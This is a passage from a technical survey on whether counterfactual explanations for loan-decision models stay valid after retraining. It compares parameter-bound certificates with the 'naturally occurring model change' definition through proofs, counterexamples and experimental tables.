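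The ratio of the sampled radius to the worst-case radius grows with the number of features, because the worst-case radius is inversely proportional to that number and the sampled radius only to its square root. With 10,000 features and the same margin, the sampled radius would be about fifty times the worst-case one. The networks in the table have between 81 and 371 parameters, and a linear model with that many features would have a ratio of roughly 5 to 10. The measured ratios are smaller, probably because many of a network's parameters have little effect on the score of any one input.

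The sampled radius also depends on α and R. When both are 0.6, the formula requires at most two draws, and the average radius on the diabetes dataset rises from 0.17 to 2.46. A sampled radius therefore means little unless the developer also reports these two settings.

The looser test gives applicants advice that is easier to follow. Marzari and colleagues built APΔS into a search that starts with a close counterfactual and allows a greater distance each time the test fails, then compared it with the same kind of search using the strict test. At the same radii, the APΔS search returned closer counterfactuals on all four datasets, by about 10% on consumer credit and 64% on diabetes.

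### Is the next model a random draw?

The share R describes models drawn uniformly from a box around the old parameters, with each parameter moving independently. Neither version of the paper shows that retraining produces models distributed this way, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does.

Retraining fits all the weights to the same data, so they may move together. Suppose a lender uses the linear model above, and new data show that defaults have become more common. Retraining lowers every weight by 0.011. The new model is well inside the radius of 0.05, but the score at x' falls by 1.1 and the lender rejects the applicant. A uniform sample from the box almost never moves all 100 weights in the same direction, so models like this one barely affect the sampled guarantee.

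Coordinated movements can also be harmless, as in the invented income model, where doubling both parameters changed no decisions. Independent draws do not reproduce these movements either, so the share of random models that accept x' can be higher or lower than the chance that the retrained model accepts it. The sampled radius can also be too small. When Marzari and colleagues retrained their networks, the largest parameter movement on each dataset exceeded even the average sampled radius.

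Unlike the strict certificate, the sampled one does not protect an applicant from a lender that chooses its parameters to reject them, since the lender can pick a model from the uncovered 0.5%. It also covers each counterfactual separately, although all applicants face the same new model. If 200 applicants would each be rejected by a different 0.5% of the possible models, with no overlap, then every possible new model rejects one of them.

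The sample-size formula holds for any distribution, with or without a box, provided that the future model is drawn from the same distribution as the sampled models. A lender could therefore retrain its network 1,378 times on plausible new data and check x' against each result. The guarantee would then apply to retraining, but the lender would have to do all of those training runs and decide what new data to expect. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* (2025) takes a related approach, modelling changes in the data because bounds on the parameters can be hard to estimate and too restrictive in practice.

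## What is a naturally occurring change, and what does it guarantee?

The strict and the sampled certificates both define a small change to a model as a small movement of its parameters. Hamman and colleagues object that parameters can move far while predictions on realistic cases barely change. In an extreme case, two hidden nodes in a ReLU network swap places, along with all their connections, and every input gets exactly the same score as before. But if one node had an incoming weight of 2 where the other had −3, that parameter has moved by 5, well beyond any radius in the last two sections. Networks trained from different starting weights can differ in this and many other ways and still make nearly the same predictions.

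Their definition of a naturally occurring change therefore limits predictions instead of parameters.

### Two earlier methods

The new definition builds on two methods that judge a counterfactual by how the base model behaves around it.

In 2021, Black and colleagues proposed stable neighbour search, which starts from any counterfactual and looks within a set distance for a point where the score is high and changes slowly. A model m is γ-Lipschitz if |m(a) − m(b)| ≤ γ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b, so the Lipschitz constant γ limits how fast the score can change. Ideally the search would maximise the score minus the Lipschitz constant near the candidate point, but that constant takes a lot of computation to find. Black and colleagues instead maximise the average score at ten points on the line from the all-zero input to the candidate.

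Their theorem only partly supports this. It assumes that retraining changes only the last layer, and by a bounded amount. It limits how much the gradients near the counterfactual change, but not how often counterfactuals fail. The experiments are stronger evidence. Black and colleagues retrained 100 networks from new seeds on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity loan applications. Stable neighbour search cut the failure rate of the closest counterfactuals from 61% to zero, but increased their average Euclidean distance to the explained input from 0.11 to 1.71.

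In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022), Dutta, Long and colleagues introduced RobX for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. They had already objected to parameter bounds because retraining can rearrange the trees with little effect on decisions. But retraining still breaks counterfactuals. When they dropped a single case from a German credit dataset and retrained, about 27% of the closest counterfactuals from two standard methods failed.

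RobX draws 1,000 random points around a candidate and computes the mean of their scores minus the standard deviation. If the result is below a threshold τ, RobX moves the candidate step by step towards nearby training points that pass, until the candidate passes too. In one test, Dutta and colleagues trained the new models on a different half of the HELOC training data. For one base method, RobX raised validity from 18.7% to 100%, but also raised the average change required of the applicant from 0.19 to 1.55.

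RobX also has a guarantee. Suppose the changed model's score at x' has a mean above the RobX score and a standard deviation of at most V. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, and here it gives

Pr(M(x') < 0.5) ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

With τ = 0.8 and V = 0.1, at most 10% of changed models reject x'. The guarantee applies to training points that pass the test, but RobX often returns a point partway to one. The guarantee is also loose. On HELOC, Dutta and colleagues set τ to 0.65, where the same V would allow 31% of changed models to reject x'. RobX has done much better in practice, with validity never below 99.4% in the 2026 benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba.

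### The three conditions

Hamman and colleagues kept the random sampling from RobX and the Lipschitz constant from stable neighbour search, and stated which model changes they had in mind. A naturally occurring model change meets three conditions, where u stands for any input:

1. **Expectation:** E[M(u)] = m(u) for every u. The average score over all the models that retraining might produce equals the base model's score.
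2. **Lipschitz bound:** |M(a) − M(b)| ≤ γ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b, with the same γ for every possible M.
3. **Variance:** Var[M(u)] ≤ ν for every u on the data manifold, where ν is a small constant.

For example, a realistic applicant with a score of 0.7 might get 0.65 or 0.75 after retraining, with equal probability. The mean is still 0.7 and the variance is 0.0025.

Under these conditions, M can have more layers than m or completely different weights, and its scores can vary much more away from the data manifold than on it. This fits the observation that retraining moves the decision boundary most where data are sparse. The first condition is strict because it requires an exact match at every input. A later section covers whether it can be loosened. The definition does not specify how small ν has to be.

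The first and third conditions together provide a link to model multiplicity. Because M(u) has mean m(u), its variance is the expected squared difference between the two models:

E[(M(u) − m(u))²] = Var[M(u)] ≤ ν.

An average absolute difference can't exceed the square root of the average squared difference, so E|M(u) − m(u)| ≤ √ν at each realistic input. The same limit then holds for the average over any n realistic inputs u₁, …, uₙ:

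E[(1/n) Σ |M(uᵢ) − m(uᵢ)|] ≤ √ν.

If ν is 0.01, a changed model's scores differ from the old ones by at most 0.1 on average. Decisions can still change, because ν limits only the differences in scores. The closest counterfactual scores 0.5, so if the changed models' scores spread evenly around 0.5, about half of the models reject it, however small ν is. Hamman and colleagues therefore needed a way to identify counterfactuals with enough margin.

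### Stability and Theorem 1

Their measure is called stability. Take the counterfactual x' and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its features. Repeating this k times gives the points X₁, …, X_k. The stability of x' is

R(x') = (1/k) Σ [m(Xᵢ) − γ‖Xᵢ − x'‖].

The first term is the base model's average score around x'. The second is a distance penalty that accounts for the largest amount any changed model's score could differ between x' and the sampled points.

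Theorem 1 also uses the average gap between the two models on those points,

Z = (1/k) Σ [m(Xᵢ) − M(Xᵢ)].

Let γ_m be the Lipschitz constant of the base model, and suppose that |E[Z|M] − E[Z]| < ε' for every possible M. Then for any ε greater than 2ε',

Pr(M(x') ≥ R(x') − ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²)).

A counterfactual whose stability is at least 0.5 + ε therefore stays valid with at least this probability, taken over the random choices of M and the points.

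The proof has five steps:

1. Every changed model is γ-Lipschitz, so M(x') ≥ M(Xᵢ) − γ‖Xᵢ − x'‖ for each sampled point. The inequality also holds for the average over all k points.
2. Replacing M(Xᵢ) with m(Xᵢ) in that average changes it by Z, which gives M(x') ≥ R(x') − Z. M(x') can then fall below R(x') − ε only if Z exceeds ε.
3. By the expectation condition, E[Z] = 0.
4. Now fix one changed model M. Both m and M are Lipschitz, so shifting the sampled points slightly changes Z only slightly. More precisely, Z is a Lipschitz function of the noise, with constant (γ_m + γ)/√k. A standard result on normal noise, the Gaussian concentration inequality, then limits the probability that Z exceeds its average for this M by t or more to exp(−kt² / (2(γ_m + γ)²σ²)).
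5. Under the side assumption, the average of Z for this M is below ε'. For Z to reach ε, it must exceed that average by more than ε − ε', which is more than ε/2 because ε > 2ε'. Putting t = ε/2 into the formula turns the 2 in the denominator into an 8. The result is the same for every M, so it also holds when M is random.

The variance condition does not appear in any of these steps. The side assumption in step 5 takes its place.

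### What the side assumption rules out

E[Z|M] is the average of Z over all possible samples once M is fixed. Since E[Z] = 0, the assumption amounts to |E[Z|M]| < ε'. Every changed model the lender could end up with must therefore have an average score around x' that is within ε' of the base model's. The expectation condition doesn't imply this, because it only requires these differences from the base model to average to zero across the changed models.

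Suppose the base model gives x' and every point near it a score of 0.58. Retraining raises or lowers all these scores by 0.1, with equal probability. The expected score is still 0.58 and the variance is 0.01, so all three conditions can hold. But half of the changed models score x' at 0.48 and reject it.

Without the side assumption, the theorem's formula would give the wrong answer here. Suppose there are 20 features, the Lipschitz bounds are 1, k = 1,000, ε = 0.05, and the noise is very small, at σ = 0.001. The distance penalty is 0.004, so the stability is about 0.576 and x' passes easily. The formula gives a failure probability of almost zero, but the true probability is one half. The side assumption excludes this case because E[Z|M] is either 0.1 or −0.1 and ε would have to be above 0.2.

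Drawing a million points instead of a thousand would give a more precise average for the base model, but no information about which model will replace it. The theorem's probability mostly concerns the sampling. If the lender could compute the averages exactly, the side assumption would guarantee M(x') ≥ R(x') − ε' for every allowed M, with no probability involved.

The lender cannot check the assumption in advance either, since computing E[Z|M] requires M. Once M exists, the lender can run x' through it instead. *Generally-Occurring Model Change for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Xu and Wu, 2024) calls the assumption "not natural" and proves a theorem without it for a looser definition of model change.

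Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Algorithmic Recourse Under Model Multiplicity With Probabilistic Guarantees*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, replace the assumption with a limit on variance. They assume that the variance of M's score, averaged over the noisy neighbourhood of x', is at most α. The guarantee becomes

Pr(M(x') ≥ R(x') − ε) ≥ (1 − α/ε²)(1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²))).

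This version separates the two risks. The first factor, which represents the risk from the model, does not depend on k, while the second approaches 1 as k grows. At ε = 0.05, the first factor reaches 0.95 only if α is at most 0.000125. The changed models' scores around x' would then have a typical spread of about 0.011, which is a strict requirement for networks retrained from scratch. The original variance condition can't guarantee this limit, because it covers only inputs on the data manifold, and noise in every feature may push many of the sampled points off it.

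The definition also supports a simpler guarantee that needs no sampling and no side assumption. The expectation condition sets the mean of M(x') to m(x'), so the Cantelli argument behind RobX applies directly. For a realistic counterfactual with m(x') above 0.5,

Pr(M(x') < 0.5) ≤ ν / (ν + (m(x') − 0.5)²).

If x' has a score of 0.8, at most 10% of changed models reject it when ν is 0.01, and fewer than 3% when ν is 0.0025. To use this bound, the lender needs a value for ν, and the obvious way to estimate it is to retrain the model many times.

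### The cost of the distance penalty

Even with the side assumption granted, few counterfactuals can meet the theorem's requirement. Take 20 features, σ = 0.1, Lipschitz bounds of 1, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. The theorem then gives a probability above 99.9%, provided ε' is below 0.025. But with noise in 20 features, the average sampled point lies about 0.44 from x', so the distance penalty is 0.44. For the stability to reach 0.55, the base model's average score around x' must be at least

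0.5 + 0.05 + 0.44 = 0.99.

The penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. The version of HELOC that Hamman and colleagues used has 40 features, which raises the penalty to about 0.63 and the required average to 1.18. No counterfactual can meet that requirement, because scores cannot exceed 1.

Less noise would reduce the penalty. At σ = 0.01 and 20 features, the required average is only about 0.59, and the sampling error is smaller too. But the side assumption becomes harder to satisfy. In a wide neighbourhood, places where M scores higher than m can offset places where it scores lower. With almost no noise, every sampled point is very close to x', so the assumption requires M(x') itself to be within ε' of m(x'), which is nearly what the theorem is supposed to prove.

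The other obstacle is γ, which must cover every model that retraining might produce and is usually unknown. One estimate uses the steepest change in the base model's score between x' and any sampled point. In the journal version, Hamman and colleagues show that such estimates can need a very large number of samples. With 20 features, σ = 0.1 and the other constants in their formula set to 1, estimating stability to within 0.01 takes more than 10¹³ samples in the worst case.

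### The relaxed score

In practice, Hamman and colleagues use a relaxed score that doesn't require γ:

R̂(x') = (1/k) Σ [m(Xᵢ) − |m(x') − m(Xᵢ)|].

The relaxed score replaces the distance penalty with the actual differences in the base model's score around x'. A sampled point that scores higher than x' contributes m(x'), and one that scores lower by s contributes m(x') − 2s. The relaxed score is therefore m(x') minus twice the average shortfall of the sampled points, counting higher-scoring points as a shortfall of zero. If x' scores 0.8 and two sampled points score 0.9 and 0.7, the shortfalls are 0 and 0.1, and the relaxed score is 0.7.

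This penalty is much smaller than the original. Suppose the score rises linearly with a slope of 1, and again take 20 features and σ = 0.1. The average difference in score between x' and a sampled point is about 0.08, while the distance penalty is 0.44. The distance penalty is larger because it is the difference we would get if every sampled point lay in the steepest direction, and with 20 features the score changes little in most random directions.

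The theorem does not cover the relaxed score, as Hamman and colleagues acknowledge. The original penalty accounted for the steepest changed model, but the relaxed penalty measures only the current model, and a retrained model may be steeper. Since |m(x') − m(Xᵢ)| is never greater than γ‖Xᵢ − x'‖, the relaxed score is never lower than the original stability score, so a counterfactual can easily pass the relaxed test and fail the original one.

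*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same formula to language models fine-tuned to classify rows of a table, to estimate which predictions would stay the same if the fine-tuning were repeated, for example with a new seed. The paper also proves a guarantee for that setting, but the proof relies on a separate assumption about the fine-tuned models, so it does not repair Theorem 1.

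### T-Rex and the 2023 experiments

Hamman and colleagues used the relaxed score in two search methods. T-Rex:I starts from any counterfactual and moves it in small steps in the direction that raises the relaxed score fastest, until the score reaches a threshold τ or the method reaches its step limit. T-Rex:NN searches the training data as RNCE does, but tests candidates with the relaxed score. The journal version adds a third method, which searches a compressed representation of the data to keep counterfactuals realistic.

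The 2023 experiments used a base network with two hidden layers of 128 nodes. Counterfactuals generated for this network were tested on 50 retrained networks, once with only the starting weights changed and once with 1% of the training data also removed. The experiments used 1,000 sampled points per counterfactual, with σ = 0.1. The table gives the HELOC results, where cost is the total change across all features, each scaled from 0 to 1.

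| Method | Cost | Valid after new starting weights | Valid after 1% of data removed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest counterfactual | 0.40 | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Closest, then T-Rex:I | 1.02 | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Closest, then stable neighbour search | 1.20 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| ROAR | 1.69 | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Nearest accepted training point | 1.91 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| T-Rex:NN | 2.50 | 84.0% | 84.0% |

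T-Rex:I raised validity from 38.8% to 98.2%, but applicants had to change about two and a half times as much. It matched the validity of stable neighbour search with slightly smaller changes. On German credit data, validity rose from 58.8% to 98.0%, and the size of the required change more than tripled, from 1.42 to 4.81. Hamman and colleagues chose τ to produce high validity, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than the validity figures.

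These results support the relaxed score as a rule of thumb, but they do not test Theorem 1. With 40 features, no counterfactual on HELOC could have met the theorem's requirement at this σ and a Lipschitz bound of 1. The theorem also applies only to counterfactuals on the data manifold, and a standard outlier detector classed about 31% of T-Rex:I's HELOC counterfactuals as anomalous. T-Rex:NN's counterfactuals failed more often, although the detector classed only 4% of them as anomalous, so being realistic was evidently not enough to make a counterfactual robust.

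Hamman and colleagues also tested whether the parts of the relaxed score help, comparing it on German credit data with two simpler measures, the plain score m(x') and the average score around x'. At every threshold, the relaxed score gave the highest validity but also the greatest distance from the original input, because a counterfactual has to move further to pass a stricter test. The relaxed score was not always better at similar distances. The plain score with τ = 0.9 achieved 79.5% validity at a distance of 2.24, while the relaxed score with τ = 0.5 achieved 66.9% at 2.33. At greater distances the relaxed score did better, with 86.0% at 2.77, compared with 84.8% at 3.01 for the average score. On this dataset, much of the benefit came from requiring a higher score.

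Dutta and colleagues found something similar for tree ensembles on HELOC. Requiring a score of 0.75 instead of 0.5 raised the validity of one method's counterfactuals from 29.5% to 98.9%, and kept them closer to the original inputs than adding RobX did. However, many of these counterfactuals were unrealistic.

### Targeted changes

The impossibility result from the first section says that no counterfactual survives every similar model. It relies on a targeted change that resets the score at or around x' to 1 − m(x'). In the journal version, Hamman and colleagues suggest that a deliberately corrupted training case could produce such a model.

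If the change affects only the single point x', it breaks the Lipschitz condition. Suppose m(x') is 0.8 and the change lowers the score at x' to 0.2. Inputs arbitrarily close to x' still score about 0.8. No finite γ allows such a jump, and no ReLU network can produce one, because its output is continuous. If the lender is certain to make this change, it also breaks the expectation condition, since the expected score at x' is then 0.2. The one-point example is therefore not a counterexample to Theorem 1.

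Dutta and colleagues have their own impossibility result, in which the new model reverses every decision by giving each input a score of 1 − m(u). That model is exactly as smooth as the old one, so it satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and only the expectation condition rules it out.

A targeted change can satisfy the Lipschitz condition if it is wide enough. Suppose the base model scores 0.8 everywhere around x', and γ is 1. A saboteur can lower the score to just under 0.5 at x' and let it rise with a slope of 1 until it returns to 0.8 about 0.3 away from x'. With 20 features and σ = 0.1, fewer than 2% of the sampled points fall inside this region. The average score around x' drops by less than 0.01, so even the side assumption with ε' just below 0.025 doesn't exclude the sabotaged model.

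The distance penalty protects against this. The stability of x' is 0.8 − 0.44 = 0.36, so the theorem does not guarantee its validity. If the surrounding scores were 0.99, as the theorem requires, a dent deep enough to reject x' would have to be about 0.49 wide in every direction. A dent that wide would lower the average by more than 0.025, which violates the side assumption. The relaxed score does not provide this protection. It has no penalty where the base model is flat, so x' would have a relaxed score of 0.8 even though the saboteur defeated it.

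## Does either definition cover the other?

Neither definition covers the other, so a guarantee for naturally occurring changes does not necessarily protect applicants against every plausible model shift. Marzari and colleagues stated this as a lemma in 2024 and used one small network to prove each direction. The lemma is correct, but their first example depends on a tiny difference whose sign they got wrong, and their second does not meet Hamman and colleagues' definition. Simpler examples prove both directions.

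The two definitions are awkward to compare directly because a plausible model shift produces one particular new model, while a naturally occurring change is random. Marzari and colleagues therefore make the plausible shift random too, by drawing models uniformly from the bounded set.

### Bounded changes that are not naturally occurring

Their first network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU nodes and six weights:

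M(x) = w₅ · ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₃x₂) + w₆ · ReLU(w₂x₁ + w₄x₂).

In the base model, w₁ and w₅ are 1, w₄ is 0.6, w₆ is −1, and the other two weights are 0. The explained input [0.9, 0.9] scores 0.36. The paper prints 0.46, but the input is rejected at either score. The counterfactual [1, 0.8] scores 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

Now let each weight move independently and uniformly by up to 0.3. Marzari and colleagues state that the expected score at the counterfactual is then greater than 0.52, which would break the expectation condition. They do not work out the value, but it takes only three steps:

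1. The first hidden node receives w₁ + 0.8w₃, which is never below 0.7 − 0.24 = 0.46. The ReLU cut-off therefore never applies, and the node's average value is 1. Since w₅ also averages 1 and moves independently, this half of the network contributes 1.
2. The second hidden node receives w₂ + 0.8w₄, which averages 0.48 but can fall as low as −0.06. In about 1 model in 160 it is negative, and ReLU replaces it with zero. This raises the node's average value by 0.06³ / (6 × 0.6 × 0.48) = 0.000125.
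3. The outgoing weight w₆ averages −1, so the expected score is 1 − 0.480125 = 0.519875.

The expected score is 0.000125 below 0.52, not above it. The conclusion still holds because the definition requires equality. However, the sampled models' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.37, so a simulation would need roughly 24 million models for a 50% chance of detecting such a small difference at the 5% significance level.

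A more convincing example changes one weight in the same way every time. If retraining always raises w₅ from 1 to 1.1, the counterfactual always scores 0.62, so its expected score is also 0.62. The parameters have moved by only 0.1, but the change is not naturally occurring. The same argument works at any radius, because even a very small fixed increase in w₅ changes the expected score.

The uniform draws also violate the variance condition much more clearly than the expectation condition. A standard deviation of 0.37 means a variance of about 0.14, and close to half of the sampled models reject the counterfactual. If the counterfactual is a realistic case, that variance is too large to count as "small" under any reading.

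Some bounded changes meet all three conditions. Suppose retraining moves only w₅, up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. The score is linear in w₅, so its expected value stays the same at every input. With features between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.0001. The two classes therefore overlap, and Marzari and colleagues overstate what the lemma proves when they call the two notions "orthogonal".

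A small radius can guarantee every requirement of the second definition except an unchanged expected score. In the two-feature logistic model σ(−x₁ + x₂) from the interval certificate, the features lie between 0 and 1 and each weight moves by at most 0.1. The raw score therefore moves by at most 0.2 and the final score by at most 0.05, so the variance cannot exceed 0.0025. Bounded weights also limit how steep the model can become. A later section discusses whether it is reasonable to require an unchanged expected score.

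### Naturally occurring changes that are not bounded

The reverse direction needs a change that leaves predictions alone while the parameters move arbitrarily far. Marzari and colleagues use a network with one input and one adjustable parameter θ:

M(x) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x − θ)).

They set θ to the largest input in the dataset. Every case in the dataset then scores exactly 0.5, and increasing θ by any amount leaves these scores unchanged. No finite radius contains all of these increases.

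But the scores do change for inputs outside the dataset. If the largest input in the dataset is 1 and θ rises from 1 to 2, the score of an input of 1.5 rises from 0 to 0.5, which changes its classification from rejection to acceptance. Hamman and colleagues require the expected score to stay the same at every possible input, including unrealistic ones. Making the increase random does not meet this requirement, because increasing θ never lowers a score and always raises some. The example works only if the expectation condition applies to the dataset alone.

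Rescaling a neuron gives an example without this problem. We can multiply the incoming weights and bias of any hidden neuron in a ReLU network by a number c > 0, and divide its outgoing weights by c. Because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), the neuron's output is also multiplied by c, and dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels this change exactly. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a line-by-line proof for fully connected networks.

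In the six-weight network, setting c to 1,000 for the first hidden node changes w₁ from 1 to 1,000 and w₅ from 1 to 0.001. The counterfactual still scores 1,000 × 0.001 − 0.48 = 0.52, and every other input keeps its score too. All three conditions hold because the expected score is the same everywhere, the variance is zero, and the network is as steep as before. But the largest parameter change is 999, and it grows with c, so for any radius, some rescaled copy of the network lies outside it.

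Swapping hidden nodes, which *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes alongside rescaling, would not be enough here, because a network allows only finitely many swaps and a large enough radius would cover them all.

Some training methods rescale networks on purpose. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) rescales a network's starting weights to speed up training. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this gave the same accuracy as ordinary training with about two-thirds as many passes through the data. Rescaling can have this effect because rescaled copies of a network make identical predictions at first but respond differently to further training. If a lender rescaled its network, its decisions would stay the same until the next update, which could produce a different model than it would have without rescaling.

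A lender could undo swaps and rescalings before measuring the distance, which would remove differences that have no effect on predictions. The strict certificate would remain correct, because two networks that compute the same function give the counterfactual the same score. But networks trained from different starting weights would still differ, since they also make somewhat different predictions.

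To measure how far apart such networks can be, Kostrzewa and Zięba trained ten networks from independent starting weights on resampled data. The largest parameter distance from the base model was 0.62 to 0.71 on breast cancer data and 0.89 to 0.96 on diabetes data, roughly 80 to 100 times the distance after a short incremental update. Predictions changed much less. Across their four datasets, retraining from a new seed changed 4.6% of test decisions, and the average score difference was 0.036. They did not undo swaps or rescalings before comparing parameters, so these may account for part of the distance.

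They also ran APΔS, the sampling-based method of Marzari and colleagues, with the larger radii in a small trial with five applicants and three base networks per dataset. It found no counterfactual for any applicant. A radius large enough to include independently trained networks can therefore be too large to be useful, even when those networks mostly agree.

### How often sampled changes break the expectation condition

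Marzari and colleagues also tested the first half of the lemma on trained networks, using three datasets that cover credit risk, spam emails and the popularity of online news articles. For each dataset, they trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 nodes and generated counterfactuals for ten inputs. They then drew 1,000 or 10,000 models at each of four radii from 0.05 to 0.3.

For each counterfactual, they used a t-test to check whether the drawn models' average score equalled the base model's score. They also reported the average difference between the scores, which the table gives for 10,000 models. The share of counterfactuals for which the test rejected equality is in brackets.

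| Radius | Credit | Spam | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.022 (90%) | 0.017 (70%) | 0.033 (80%) |
| 0.1 | 0.047 (100%) | 0.035 (100%) | 0.063 (100%) |
| 0.2 | 0.086 (100%) | 0.064 (100%) | 0.141 (100%) |
| 0.3 | 0.140 (90%) | 0.087 (100%) | 0.173 (100%) |

Over both sample sizes, the test rejected equality for 50% to 100% of counterfactuals, and the average differences ran from 0.008 to 0.207.

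The rejection rates are a poor measure of how much the definitions disagree. A t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, which is s/√n when the scores of n models have standard deviation s, so with more models the test can detect smaller differences. If s is 0.1, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects equality once the average difference exceeds about 0.005 with 1,000 models, 0.0016 with 10,000 and 0.00016 with a million. Randomly moving the weights of a nonlinear network will almost always shift its average score a little, as the cut-off did in the six-weight example, so with enough models the test would reject equality almost everywhere, even where the shift is trivial.

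The results on spam emails show this effect. At a radius of 0.05, increasing the number of models from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the rejection rate from 50% to 70%, while the average difference barely changed, from 0.018 to 0.017. Each dataset had ten counterfactuals, so the higher rejection rate reflects only two more rejections.

The sizes of the differences are more useful, because a lender can compare them with a counterfactual's margin above 0.5. An applicant who scores 0.6 would stay above 0.5 after a drop of 0.02, but not after a drop of 0.2. But the largest differences come from a radius of 0.3, well above the 0.02 to 0.11 that Marzari and colleagues used to generate robust counterfactuals. At a radius of 0.05, none of the averages exceeded 0.034.

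Even the sizes of the differences need some caution, because Marzari and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged signed or absolute values. An average of absolute differences would be above zero even if the expectation condition held exactly, because higher-scoring models could not offset lower-scoring ones. On credit data at a radius of 0.05, the average rose from 0.008 with 1,000 models to 0.022 with 10,000. Sampling more models should not by itself nearly triple an average, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the choice of counterfactuals. Marzari and colleagues also describe the t-test as one-sided, so it would miss shifts in the other direction.

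### Why a certificate for one does not transfer

Showing that a guarantee fails to transfer requires a counterfactual that is guaranteed under one definition but becomes invalid after a change the other allows. The lemma alone does not provide one. Rescaling can move a network outside any radius, but the network still accepts exactly the same applicants, so no counterfactual becomes invalid.

For the strict certificate, take [0.7, 0.86] in the two-feature logistic model. It scores 0.54 and is Δ-robust at a radius of 0.1. Suppose that retraining produces one of two models with equal probability:

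M(u) = m(u) + 0.2 · m(u)(1 − m(u)) or M(u) = m(u) − 0.2 · m(u)(1 − m(u)).

The change is naturally occurring because the expected score equals m(u) at every input, the variance is at most 0.0025, and neither model is more than 1.2 times as steep as the base model. But the counterfactual scores 0.59 under the first model and 0.49 under the second, so half of the changed models reject an applicant whose advice was certified.

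A logistic model with 100 features, each with a weight of 0.01, illustrates the opposite direction. At a counterfactual where every feature equals 1, the raw score is 1 and the final score is 0.73. The model is very flat, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature hardly affects the score. With a Lipschitz bound of 0.05, twice the base model's steepest slope, the distance penalty is only 0.05 and the stability is about 0.68. With 1,000 sampled points and ε = 0.05, the theorem of Hamman and colleagues implies that the counterfactual will almost certainly stay valid under any change that meets the theorem's assumptions. Yet lowering every weight by 0.011, well within a radius of 0.02, reduces the raw score to −0.1 and the final score to 0.475, which invalidates the counterfactual.

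These examples are artificial, but bounded guarantees may not carry over to real retraining either. On breast cancer data, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that counterfactuals from APΔS stayed valid 94% of the time under random bounded changes, but 16% of the time under a new architecture and 11% under a new seed. The method's certificate doesn't cover retraining, so these failures don't contradict it.

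The table compares what each definition allows.

| Change | Plausible model shift | Naturally occurring model change |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Only if the new parameters stay within the radius | Yes, if the three conditions hold |
| New architecture | No | Yes, if the three conditions hold |
| Large parameter moves | No | Yes, without limit, if the three conditions hold |
| Hostile changes | Yes, within the radius | No, if the change always lowers the score at x' |

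The conditions matter most when the architecture changes. In their journal version, Hamman and colleagues say that a shared Lipschitz bound is more likely to hold if the models have roughly similar architectures. Switching from a neural network to a decision tree violates the bound, because a tree's score jumps between values. Their definition therefore does not cover every change of model type, although they list such changes among the reasons lenders update their models.

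After retraining, a lender can check whether the strict certificate still applies. But the lender can't establish that the change was naturally occurring by measuring the new model alone, because the expectation and variance are taken over all the models that retraining could have produced.

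## Must the explained input keep its class?

Retraining can change the decision on the original application as well as on the counterfactual. For instance, a lender's new model might accept an applicant earning £30,000 whom the old model rejected. Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual still counts as robust when this can happen.

### Two versions of Δ-robustness

In their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues require the explained input x to keep its class. They call a set Δ of plausible model shifts sound if the interval abstraction of the base model still puts x in its original class. For a rejected applicant, the highest score within the intervals must be below 0.5. They define Δ-robustness only for sound sets because robustness "becomes vacuous" when a shift changes the class of x. They don't explain why, but it is probably because they define a counterfactual as an input that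 the model places in the opposite class from x. If a changed model accepts x, there is no rejection to overturn, so the original counterfactual x' is no longer one for that model.

In the 2024 article, Jiang and colleagues dropped soundness from the definition of Δ-robustness and called a counterfactual strictly Δ-robust if Δ is also sound for x.

They still describe soundness as a safety requirement and concede that without it some allowed model might accept both x and x'. But they make the check optional in their algorithms because "in many applications" it isn't required, citing ROAR and RobX as examples.

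In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Jiang and colleagues had already pointed out that Δ may be unsound for x because of only a few models, so testing counterfactuals against the whole set can still be useful. They did this for five rejected applicants in the home-equity loan data, generating 20 counterfactuals for each and using the interval test to filter out those that were not Δ-robust.

### What each outcome means

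A changed model can accept or reject each of x and x', which gives four possible outcomes. In the table, the applicant earned £30,000 and the lender advised earning £45,000.

| Original application (x) | Counterfactual (x') | Example of a new rule | Does the explanation fit the new model? | Does the advice work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Accepted | Minimum income of £40,000 | Yes | Yes, and the applicant had to change something |
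| Accepted | Accepted | Minimum income of £28,000 | No, the contrast is gone | Yes, but the applicant could have changed nothing |
| Rejected | Rejected | Minimum income of £50,000 | No, the contrast is gone | No |
| Accepted | Rejected | Maximum income of £40,000, as in a subsidised scheme | No, the contrast is reversed | No, and following it costs the applicant the loan |

The explanation stays true of the old model in every row, so the fourth column shows whether it would also be true of the new model.

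Δ-robustness rules out the two outcomes in which the new model rejects x'. Soundness also rules out the outcome in which the new model accepts both inputs (the second row), and this is the only difference between the strict and ordinary definitions.

In that row, an applicant who followed the advice gets the loan. The advice was that £45,000 would be enough, and it is. Only the stronger claim, that £30,000 is too little, is false under the new model. The applicant may have wasted a year's effort, but requiring soundness wouldn't have prevented that. It would only have stopped the lender from certifying advice that worked. A lender could reduce the waste by running old applications through each new model and telling applicants if they would now be accepted without changes.

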